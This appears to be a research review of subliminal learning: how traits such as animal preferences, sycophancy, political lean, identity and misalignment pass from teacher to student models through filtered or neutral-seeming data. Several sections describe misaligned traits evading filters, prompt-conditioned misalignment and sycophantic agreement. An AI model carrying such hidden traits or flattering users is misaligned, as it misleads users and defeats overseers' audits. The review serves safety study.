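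In the best-known experiment, the teacher is GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, instructed to love owls. The researchers give it a few numbers and ask it to continue the list. They discard every reply that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format. Then they fine-tune a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on the remaining prompts and replies, without the instruction about owls.

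The student then mentioned the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, according to *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a Nature Asia press notice about the paper. This control rules out the possibility that fine-tuning on lists of numbers changes a model's answers about animals no matter who wrote the lists. The two sets of training data differed only in the teacher's instruction, so the instruction must have caused the difference.

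The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers, and it extended to traits more like values than a favourite animal is. A student trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

### Why scoring the examples one by one finds nothing

The instruction slightly changes how often the teacher writes certain numbers. Suppose one number appears in 10% of replies from a teacher with no preference for owls and 12% of replies from the owl-loving teacher. Finding it in a single reply is very weak evidence of which teacher wrote the reply, because it shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.2. In 10,000 replies, however, the number would appear about 1,200 times instead of 1,000, and chance alone would rarely move the count by more than 60. A person or classifier that checks one reply at a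 time would miss this difference, and so would a classifier that looks for mentions of owls.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much of the effect comes from these frequencies. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any connection between a number and its neighbours or the prompt. The random lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models with 160 million parameters, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models with a billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers among GPT-4.1 nano's replies greatly weakened the effect, so the order of the numbers seems to matter more in some models than in others.

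The signal within a reply is concentrated in a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compares the probability of each token with and without the trait. In replies from an owl-loving Qwen model, the five tokens with the largest differences accounted for about 67% of the total difference. This may be why *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* had more success filtering tokens than whole examples.

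It can also be hard to know which trait to look for in the student, and testing only for the teacher's exact preference could miss much of what the teacher passed on. In Zhao and Zhong's *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher that preferred emerald raised the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". Across 900 combinations of teacher and setting, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite in 75% of cases, and a closely related one did in 56%.

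### What a shared starting point guarantees

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose the teacher and the student start with identical parameters and the teacher then changes slightly. If the student takes one small training step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any text, its parameters usually move closer to the teacher's and cannot move away from them. If the teacher's change came from a small step towards some goal, the student will usually move towards that goal too.

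The reason is easiest to see when the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let δ be the change in the teacher's parameters, and let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training text respond to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's outputs have then shifted by about Jδ. A student that takes a step of size η to match them changes its own parameters by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between the two changes is

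δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, and this one is positive unless the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs for that text. The argument doesn't depend on the subject of the text, but it does require both models to have the same J, so they need to start from the same parameters.

The guarantee also covers only the student's first training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it does not ensure that a full training run stays aligned with the teacher, especially if the teacher has moved far from the starting point. It does not strictly cover the owl experiment either, because the teacher's instructions had changed there but its parameters had not.

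Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tracked the overlap throughout the training of a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned to recognise digits with the first ten. The student started from the same initial parameters as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise.

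The student never saw a digit in training, yet it recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% expected from guessing. The gradient for matching the spare outputs and the gradient for recognising digits were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the similarity was positive on 78% of the steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the component the two gradients shared at each step, digit accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. A tiny overlap can therefore have a large effect if it persists over many steps, though a language model is far more complicated than this network.

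### One direction in the model's activations

In June 2026, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offered an account of what the student learns in language models. They argue that most of it is a single activation direction. They measured two averages over prompts about number sequences:

v_teacher = activations with the trait instruction − activations with a neutral instruction

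v_student = activations of the trained student − activations of the original model

Both models in the second line had a neutral instruction. The two directions became closely aligned during training, but their similarity stayed at about 0.1 for a student trained on an indifferent teacher's numbers.

The researchers then added v_student to the original model, which made it express the trait without any fine-tuning. Undoing the student's change along v_student removed more than half of its trait-related behaviour. When the researchers removed v_teacher from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, but kept the instruction, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait. Students did acquire it when the researchers instead added v_teacher and dropped the instruction.

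On this account, a teacher model can pass on a preference for cats through numbers. Adding a direction for cats makes the teacher more likely to talk about cats, but it also changes which digits it chooses, because of quirks in that particular model's parameters. Filtering the teacher's outputs removes the mentions of cats and leaves the digits. The student can reproduce those digits by learning the same direction, which also gives it the preference for cats.

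The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals on a Qwen model and found that the more an animal's direction changed the original model's preferences, the better the preference for that animal tended to transfer. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the direction had no effect, and none of these preferences transferred. Tang and colleagues found a similar correlation in Pythia models, but it disappeared once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's own preference. The correlation therefore supports the account less strongly than the experiments that remove and add directions do.

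*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports a similar but weaker result from a later check. The students' shift had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with the direction of the teacher's instruction, and students moved only 26% of the way along it. Blank and colleagues also say that one direction does not account for the whole effect.

### The dispute over low-rank training

Also in June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on fine-tuning with LoRA adapters. They varied the adapter's rank, which limits how many independent directions each parameter matrix can change in. Transfer was weak at low ranks, peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and fell again at high ranks. When they fine-tuned all the parameters, the effect disappeared.

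The transfer of a trait also depended heavily on the system prompt. One Qwen student was trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, it named wolves in up to 98% of its answers. With Qwen's usual prompt, it named them in about 1%, below the 9% for the untrained model. An auditor who tested this student only with the usual prompt would conclude that it had inherited no trait from its teacher.

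Blank and colleagues, working at the same time, also found no transfer when they trained all the parameters. They treat low-rank training as part of the mechanism, since a student that can change in only a few directions is more likely to learn the teacher's direction. On this view, full fine-tuning fails to transfer the trait because the student learns that direction too weakly for the trait to show.

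In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) later answered the claim that the effect is an artefact. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, but low ranks need a larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer no longer peaked at middle ranks and was strongest at the lowest. With about 26,000 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. But with 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer under full fine-tuning, in a small Pythia model.

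Low-rank training is therefore not necessary, though it makes the effect much easier to produce. Feng and colleagues suggest that any constraint favouring simple solutions does the same, and that a large dataset is such a constraint because memorising each example becomes harder than learning the teacher's overall pattern. Their explanation is still tentative. In the fully fine-tuned students that acquired the preference, the parameter change did not seem to be low-rank, which complicates the idea that they learned just one direction.

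The dispute matters for attribution because the same dataset can pass on a trait under one training method and almost nothing under another. Any measurement of a predecessor's influence would have to use the successor's training method. Small LoRA experiments could overstate the influence of a few thousand examples, while small full fine-tuning experiments could understate that of several million.

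### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found that traits mainly transfer when the teacher and student are the same model. Blank and colleagues' account offers a reason, since directions from a Qwen model helped predict numbers from a Qwen teacher, but directions from OLMo made the predictions worse.

Tang and colleagues examined this limit by comparing models that differed in one respect at a time. They used a large number of training runs and counted how often a student's probability of naming the teacher's animal was higher than that of every control student. The table gives their results for number sequences:

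| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
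| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these rates are well above chance, so a shared starting point isn't necessary. But the gains without one are usually tiny, and the largest came from long training runs that also made the Pythia students worse at predicting ordinary text.

Transfer between models was much more common in a form of distillation where the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. The training text contained no bears, but the teacher's probabilities still included those for words like "bear". In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the comparison greatly reduced transfer. This kind of transfer is therefore easier to explain than transfer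 through numbers. It may also matter more in practice, because developers increasingly use this kind of distillation in post-training.

Ordinary prose can also pass a teacher's preferences to a student from a different model family. Feng and colleagues describe follow-up work on one such case, in which the teacher's answers had passed a filter for any sign of its preference. People and language models that read the answers more closely could often still find subtle traces of it. If a preference gets past a filter, that is therefore only weak evidence that no reader could detect it in the data.

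### Sycophancy from preference pairs that look neutral

Most of this evidence comes from planted preferences for animals. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, an August 2026 paper also led by Camila Blank, is closer to real training because nobody planted the trait or filtered the data to hide it. The teachers came from different model families than the student, so the effect is not subliminal learning in the strict sense.

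In this study, OLMo 3 7B became more likely to give up a correct answer when the user objected. The objections ranged from a mild "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit a mistake. The chosen responses came from a large Qwen3 model and the rejected ones from a very small one. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses almost eliminated the tendency.

To see whether the teachers' own sycophancy explained this, the researchers had nine models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families answer the same preference prompts. They trained 15 students, each on a different pair of teachers from one family. If s_C is the sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the chosen responses, and s_R that of the model that wrote the rejected ones, the predictor was

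ln(s_C / s_R)

The logarithm in the predictor comes from DPO. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels for a response y is the logarithm of p_C(y)/p_R(y), where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the first and second models give y. DPO then trains the student to write more like the first model and less like the second, including in ways unrelated to the prompts. The large Qwen3 model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one, so the predictor is about 3.1, or −3.1 if the labels are reversed.

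The predictor explained 76% of the variation among the students (R² = 0.76). But larger models tended to be more sycophantic, so in most pairs the more sycophantic teacher was probably also the more capable one. Some other difference between large and small models could account for part of the correlation. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the choice of teachers caused the change than that the teachers' sycophancy did.

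The difference between the two teachers mattered more than the chosen responses themselves. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did, while six other methods that contrast good and bad responses produced at least as much as DPO. Mixing teachers also weakened the effect. In about half of OLMo 3's preference data, a GPT model picked the better response from a pool of 23 models, and training on only this half produced less than half the effect of the full dataset.

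The researchers looked for overt examples of flattery and found almost none. Only 4% of the data consists of conversations with more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in just 11 of these, about 0.004% of the dataset, and in those both responses comply with a reasonable request. Read literally, the data discourages flattery. A judge model found that 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with a stance taken by the user. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false claim, it was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time.

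Besides the failed attempt to remove 60,000 pairs, the team scored each pair by how well it fit a written description of sycophancy. With OLMo 3's usual DPO settings, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made a student no more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random ones, and removing the highest-scoring pairs didn't reduce sycophancy. When the team trained on random samples of different sizes, sycophancy rose steadily with sample size, roughly in step with how well the student learned the preferences overall.

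The same method for choosing pairs worked on an older preference dataset, so it probably failed on OLMo 3's data because of how the signal is spread through that data. But the experiments covered only students with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy. A better method might still find examples that matter more than the rest.

### Taking on the teacher's identity

A model can also learn to identify as its teacher. In one exploratory experiment, researchers collected several chatbots' answers to 1,000 everyday questions, dropped any that mentioned a model or company, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. After training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model identified as Claude 52.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% after training on answers written by people. GPT-4o's answers raised the rate of identifying as a GPT model from 45.5% to 70.5%.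 Answers from three other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, had little effect.

The likely explanation differs from the one for owls. Web text contains many chatbot conversations alongside the chatbots' names, so a pretrained model can learn that a writer with a certain style is usually called Claude. In line with this, the fine-tuned models tended to name older, more famous versions of Claude than the one that had taught them. Rewriting Claude's answers in crude "caveman" English removed nearly all of the effect in two of three models.

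After training on Claude's answers, a large Qwen chat model identified as Claude in 40% of its answers, compared with 4% after training on human answers. It did not take on Claude's politics, however. Asked about Taiwan, it still called the island an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers, whereas Claude hedged every time. Other sensitive questions about China gave a similar result. The researchers trained each model only once and used just 20 political questions.

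Political positions may still pass through ordinary answers. In a separate experiment, researchers trained a small Llama base model on a Qwen model's answers to 20,000 general prompts, after a filter had removed the few about sensitive Chinese topics. In a test on such topics, the Llama model denied 1% of the documented facts before this training and about 35% after it. The results of the two experiments may differ because the Llama model had not been through post-training, whereas the Qwen chat model already had settled answers to these questions. Some general political material could also have remained in the data.

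A student can also inherit a teacher's other traits without its identity. Gemma 3 becomes unusually despondent when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, and a Qwen base model trained on Gemma's answers became somewhat despondent too. Removing every answer that mentioned Google or Gemma from the training data stopped the student from identifying as Gemma but left it just as despondent. The name a model gives itself is therefore poor evidence of how much else it has inherited.

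### Attribution to a source

A trait can sometimes be traced to the source of the training data even when it can't be traced to particular examples. In the owl experiment, the trait can be traced to the teacher's instruction, although no single list of numbers stands out. In the sycophancy experiment, it can be traced to the choice of teachers, although no set of pairs stands out. Both experiments keep the prompts and the student the same and change only which teacher answers. Google DeepMind used the same approach when it replaced Gemini's answers with those of other models.

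For a developer, this means recording which model wrote each response and being able to regenerate it with another model. Swapping teachers shows only how their effects on the student differ, so if both share a trait, the swap will not reveal that either passes it on.

Researchers may sometimes be able to identify what a source contributed without training a student. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for the instruction that would make a whole dataset most probable. In theory, with enough data, this is the instruction the teacher had. They identified the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 attempts using only number sequences. The method sometimes worked even on data that had not changed the student in ordinary training. It was less reliable when the trait came from a direction added to the teacher's activations. A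 real predecessor's values also come from long training, and may not reduce to a short instruction.

A predecessor's score on a test of values doesn't determine how much its successor will inherit. Tang and colleagues trained Pythia teachers to prefer bears, using documents that stated the preference either at the beginning or at the end. The two kinds of teacher preferred bears about equally, but those trained on documents that opened with the preference passed on much less of it.

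## Training on two groups' opinions in known proportions

The simplest way to estimate how much a source contributed to a model's values is to measure the source's share of the training data. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* comes close to testing this estimate directly. The researchers trained models on two groups' answers to the same survey questions, mixed in known proportions, and found that the models' answers usually did not favor the two groups in those proportions.

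### Eleven mixtures and five training sequences

The questions come from the Pew Research Center's surveys of American adults. The researchers compared three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They kept only questions where the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They used half of each set for training, after a language model had reworded every question in 25 ways, and held out the other half.

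Each pair of groups had eleven mixtures, from 0% to 100% of one group's answers in steps of ten percentage points. Only the answers changed between mixtures. In SFT, the model learned to imitate one group's answer to each question. In DPO, the two groups' answers formed a pair, and the mixture determined how often each group's answer was the chosen one. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model answered each question eight times and earned a reward for matching one group's answer. The mixture determined the probability that each group's answer was the one rewarded.

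The researchers put the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B through five sequences of these methods, each starting with SFT. They used two scores. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of questions on which a model gives group A's and group B's most common answer, then

agreement with A = n_A / (n_A + n_B)

If p is group A's share of the data, then

amplification = agreement − p, when p is above 0.5

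amplification = p − agreement, when p is below 0.5

Suppose 70% of the data reflect group A's opinions and the model gives A's answer to 90% of the questions. The amplification is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. A score of zero means the model's answers split in the same proportions as the data, and a negative score usually means the model's answers are less one-sided than the data.

### Familiar and new questions

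The table gives the average amplification in percentage points across the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight unbalanced mixtures that contain both groups' answers. The highest possible average is 25.

| Training sequence | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
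| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

On the questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance in the data. On new questions they still leaned towards the group that supplied more of the data, but less strongly. This lean changed mainly as a group's share rose from 30% to 70%, so a group that supplied 90% of the answers had little more influence than one that supplied 70%. The lean was about half as strong for education as for party or religion, perhaps because education links Americans' opinions on different questions less closely.

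Part of the amplification may come from the researchers' choice to count only each model's most probable option as its answer. If 70% of the training answers to each question follow group A, and a model learns to give A's answer a probability of 70%, then A's answer is the most probable option every time and the model's measured agreement with A is 100%. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) makes the more general point that sampling from a model that has accurately learned its data preserves the data's proportions, while always taking the most probable answer may not. The SFT results fit this explanation. Models trained on only one group's answers put almost all their probability on one option, while models trained on a balanced mixture spread it over the options.

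The researchers reject this explanation because amplification persisted, at a lower level, when they used the models' full probabilities. Their alternative score measures whether those probabilities are closer to group A's survey responses or to group B's. But the two groups often differ only slightly. If 55% of group A and 45% of group B agree with a statement, a model that gives "agree" a probability of 70% is 15 points from A and 25 points from B. The alternative score would count this model as entirely aligned with A, even if it had copied a 70% mixture perfectly. The SFT models may therefore have learned the proportions fairly well and exaggerated them only when they had to pick one answer.

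Amplification largely disappeared when the models learned to write out their reasoning before answering. They then agreed with each group on a share of questions that roughly matched the group's share of the data. By the end of the reasoning they were nearly certain of their answer, so reasoning may work a little like drawing a sample, committing the model to one group's answer on some questions and the other group's on the rest.

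### The order of DPO and GRPO

The two sequences that ended in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, amplified the imbalance least, especially when DPO came before it. Reinforcement learning might seem likely to amplify an imbalance most, because if group A's answer is rewarded 70% of the time, a model gets the most reward by always giving that answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that maximising reward with no other constraint leads a model to express only the majority's opinion.

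The researchers suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its eight responses to a question nearly always agree. The responses then earn almost the same reward, so GRPO has little to learn from. DPO doesn't depend on the model's own responses, so it works just as well after GRPO. When DPO came last, with balanced data in the earlier stages and 60% Democratic answers in the last, Llama agreed with Democrats on 77% of the covered questions. When GRPO came last, agreement was only 74%, even with 80% Democratic answers. Amplification may therefore be low in that sequence because GRPO had little effect, rather than because the model copied the data accurately.

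### Undoing an earlier preference

The researchers also tested whether later training could remove a model's existing preference. They used SFT to make eleven Llama models, ranging from one that never sided with Democrats to one that almost always did, then trained each further on every mixture.

A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data restored balance in all eleven models, whereas DPO on balanced data changed their leanings only slightly. After DPO on the same balanced dataset, a model could therefore lean Republican or Democratic, depending on its earlier training. The table shows how much of the new data had to come from the opposing party before a model agreed with that party on more than 60% of the questions.

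| Second stage | Model first trained only on Republican answers | Model first trained only on Democratic answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60% | 60% |
| DPO | 80% | 70% |
| GRPO | Never switched | Never switched, but became balanced at 80% |

The Republican model stayed Republican even when GRPO rewarded only Democratic answers, probably because it gave those answers too rarely to earn the reward. Earlier preferences persisted under DPO, which may also help explain why *Value Drifts* found that standard preference training rarely changed the values that SFT had set.

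These comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of the training method, because the learning rate for SFT was 40 times that for DPO and GRPO. With larger steps, DPO and GRPO might have overwritten more of the earlier preference. The combination of methods also mattered. When SFT was followed by DPO and then GRPO, no final mixture could restore balance in 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the Qwen models and 8 of the OLMo models. This sequence exaggerated new data the least but preserved old preferences the most, so a source's influence can't be calculated from one fixed weight for each method.

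Two finished models with the same lean may also have acquired it at different training stages, and a test of their opinions would not reveal the difference. In another experiment, the researchers halved the change that the last stage had made to a model's parameters. In two-stage models that had favoured Democrats since the first stage, this switched only 1% of Democratic answers to Republican ones. In models that favoured Republicans after the first stage and Democrats after the second, it switched 59%, or 94% when the second stage was DPO.

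### A share of which data?

In real post-training, opinions make up a small part of the data. To imitate this, the researchers added up to five exam questions for every example about party opinions. In the most diluted version of the 70% mixture, Democratic answers made up about 12% of all training examples, yet the models still amplified the imbalance between the parties. Adding one exam question per opinion example reduced amplification slightly, but adding more did not consistently reduce it further.

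A source's share of all the tokens is therefore a poor guide to its share of the model's values. In this experiment, its share of the answers to relevant questions was a much better guide. The two shares could differ greatly in practice. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classified 1.5% of the documents it sampled from OLMo 2's SFT data as left-leaning and 0.12% as right-leaning. Both are small fractions of the data, but left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by about twelve to one. The experiment's results can't be used to predict how far these documents would shift a model's values, because the documents don't give opposing answers to a fixed list of questions.

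It can also be hard to decide which data are relevant. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. Right-leaning or left-leaning answers moved the model in the same direction on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. The effect was weaker when the answers had the same content but used a chatbot's usual tone instead of academic prose. Politically balanced answers still moved the model to the right. One could not have predicted these changes from the number of examples or their average lean without knowing about the original model.

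### Opinions passed on through unrelated tasks

A source can also influence a model's opinions without supplying any. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* used pairs of Llama teachers with opposite leans, which answered 5,000 questions from each of three sets: pronoun puzzles, exam questions and school mathematics problems. It trained three smaller models on the answers, then compared the students of opposing teachers.

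On average, the students' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers'. This held for all three kinds of task and for students from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that hidden transfer doesn't require a shared starting point. But the differences were small:

| Model | Gap on covered questions | Gap on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B teachers | 62.8 points | 29.2 points |
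| Llama 3.2 3B students | 3.6 points | 3.8 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B students | 1.5 points | 1.0 point |
| OLMo 2 1B students | 5.6 points | 3.8 points |

On the covered questions, the students' gap was 2% to 9% as large as their teachers'. In the main experiments, changing the random seed typically changed a model's agreement by 1 to 8 points, so a gap this small between two individual students would mean little. The averages are more convincing because each covers 45 pairs of students.

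Some of the transfer may involve option numbers instead of opinions. The survey and the pronoun puzzles both used numbered answers, and training on the survey had made some teachers much more likely to choose a particular number. Depending on the teacher, "1" made up between 13% and 95% of the answers to the puzzles. A student could learn this tendency and then appear to favour the group whose survey answers tended to have that number. This can't be the whole explanation, because the exam questions used letters and the mathematics problems had written solutions.

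### Survey answers as a measure of values

Option numbers are a more serious problem for the main experiment. When the researchers reversed the order of the survey options but kept the numbers ascending, the effect of the data mostly reversed too. Models trained on more Democratic answers now tended to side more with Republicans. The models had evidently learned, in part, to choose particular numbers regardless of the opinions attached to them. This could also explain some of the lean on new questions. Among the religion questions used in training, for example, the evangelicals' answer had the higher number 67% of the time.

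The researchers note that ordinary chat models' answers also depend on the order of the options. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) had already found that models favoured particular letters and positions on most survey questions. The problem is common, but it still weakens the answers as a measure of values. The experiment is stronger evidence about how the proportions in a dataset affect the answers a model learns to give than about how a model acquires a political outlook.

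The way researchers collect the answers also affects the results. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared a Mistral model with American respondents to the World Values Survey, letting the model reason before each answer. The average squared difference between the model's and the respondents' answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.022 with sampled responses and 0.188 with the most probable ones. By comparison, the largest difference between any two countries in the study was 0.069.

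A model can closely match a group's average answers to individual questions without reproducing how its members' opinions are correlated. For example, someone who wants religion to have a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. With sampling and reasoning, the Mistral model closely matched Americans' average answers, but the correlations among its answers differed more from Americans' than any two countries' correlations in the comparison differed from each other.

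## Traits followed over several generations of models

In the last experiment, students took on a small part of their teachers' politics in one round of training. If a developer trains each new model partly on the previous one's outputs, a trait might fade, level off or grow over the generations. Two experiments from 2026 followed traits along such chains. One tracked a preference for owls that could pass between models only through numbers, and the other tracked seven traits that were more visible, including sycophancy and misanthropy.

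### Ten generations of number sequences

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 90 questions and answers in which every answer praised owls. Using Cloud and colleagues' method, they then had the teacher continue 30,000 lists of numbers and trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the replies that passed a numbers-only filter. That copy wrote the numbers for the next fresh copy, and so on for ten generations, so only the first teacher trained on text about owls.

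The team ran three such chains, each from a separately trained teacher, and tested the models with 20 requests to choose an animal. The table gives averages over the three chains. The last column shows the preference measured inside the model, as a fraction of the teacher's.

| Model | Answers naming an owl, usual system prompt | Answers naming an owl, empty system prompt | Internal measure, usual system prompt |
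|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 80% | 1 |
| Generation 1 | 55.6% | 1.1% | 0.75 |
| Generation 10 | 21.1% | 0% | 0.58 |

The original Qwen model did not name an owl in any of 300 answers, so a rate of 21.1% owl answers after ten generations is a clear effect. The rate fell most at the first step, the only one where the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. After that, it fell by about a tenth per generation. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the preference would disappear or settle at a low level.

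These chains were also favourable cases, because the team picked two of the three for how much of their teachers' output passed the filter. Eight teachers that differed only in their random seeds all named owls every time, but the share of their number replies that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, because some often wrote words as well. When the team cut one teacher's data to 444 examples, the number the worst teacher had supplied, its student's rate of owl answers on an earlier set of questions fell from 37% to 4%.

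### Measuring the preference inside the model

The internal measure compares models instead of texts. Let h(M, q) be the activations of one layer when model M has just read question q. For each teacher r, Vo and colleagues computed how far fine-tuning had moved the activations on average:

d_r = average over questions of [h(teacher r, q) − h(original model, q)]

To score a student in the first chain, they added the directions from the other two teachers, d₂ + d₃, and scaled the sum to length 1. If v is the result, then

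score = v · [h(student, q) − h(original model, q)]

Each student was scored using directions from teachers other than its own, so it scores well only if it moved in a way that separately trained models that prefer owls have in common. Using its own teacher's direction would have made the test partly circular, because the student would also have scored well for copying accidents of that teacher's training, such as the effect of its particular 90 examples. The questions used to build the directions were also different from those used to score the students.

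The score may reflect something other than a preference for owls. All the teachers learned from the same pool of ten enthusiastic answers, so they may also share a tone. In another chain, the teacher supplied so little usable data that its students did not acquire the preference, yet with the usual system prompt they still scored 15% to 18% as high as their teacher. The owl students also had positive scores on a direction built only from prompts about dolphins. The slow decline of the score is therefore good evidence that something from the teachers persisted, but weaker evidence that all of it concerned owls.

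### A preference that one system prompt hides

With an empty system prompt, the tenth-generation models never named an owl in 180 answers, but their internal scores stayed positive on every question, at 26% to 29% of their teachers' scores. Under the same prompt, the students that had not acquired the preference scored zero, and models descended from a teacher that had never learned about owls scored nearly zero. The difference is therefore unlikely to be a general effect of training on numbers.

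Every student had trained with Qwen's usual system prompt, so the preference probably became tied to that prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a student that preferred wolves and was similarly sensitive to its prompt, but they measured only its answers.

Vo and colleagues also took the difference between a tenth-generation student's activations and the original model's, and added it to the original model's activations as it answered. The original model then named owls in 21% of its answers with the usual prompt and 19% with the empty one. The same procedure with students from the two control chains produced no owls. So the change in the student can produce the preference even when the prompt is empty. But this doesn't show that the preference was active in the student when the prompt was empty, because the team measured the change with the usual prompt and amplified it until it was nearly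 as large as the activations themselves.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a more serious trait can also depend on the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 25% when the system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. Someone who removed the code, retrained the model and repeated only the standard test would find almost no change and conclude that the code had done no harm.

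An internal measure could catch such cases, but this one requires access to the teacher models and the original model, and knowledge of which trait to look for. It also subtracts one model's activations from another's, which makes sense only if both models started from the same parameters.

### Seven traits under three kinds of training

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) let the trait appear openly in the training data. They fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples of one trait, had it answer questions about personal dilemmas, trained the next model on the answers, and repeated the process. The traits were sycophancy, misanthropy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, a mystical "bliss", pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and the misalignment that comes from risky financial advice. A judge model scored each trait from 1 to 100. The team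 counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the first model's.

When each round of supervised fine-tuning started from the original model, rounds after the first generally changed little. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the bliss trait stayed about constant, and in some runs it lasted at least 20 rounds. With only a few dozen answers, traits often faded and occasionally grew. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples but almost vanished when that model had trained on 26.

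The team reran the cases in which a trait had grown, using new random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs that kept the same first model, but in only 1 of 170 that retrained it. The second result probably makes the effect look more fragile than it is, because many of the retrained first models may never have acquired the trait.

Roe and colleagues also had models write free-form documents to train the next generation, imitating pretraining on web text. They tested three traits this way, and 12 of 270 runs amplified one of them.

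The DPO experiments imitate a company whose users keep preferring its newest model. The chosen responses came from the predecessor and the rejected ones from the original model. Here it mattered a great deal where each round started:

| Training method | Each round starts from the original model | Each round continues from the predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Mostly constant or fading | Much the same, for hopelessness |
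| Documents | Growth in 12 of 270 runs | No clear growth, in one model |
| DPO | Mostly constant | Clear growth for bliss and superstitious optimism, moderate for misanthropy, very slight for misalignment |

As a trait grew stronger, the model's writing usually got worse. After supervised fine-tuning, the superstitious model produced almost nothing but lucky emojis, and a hopeless model kept repeating "I'm sorry". Continued DPO did less harm. The judge still rated most answers as coherent, although the sentences became very short.

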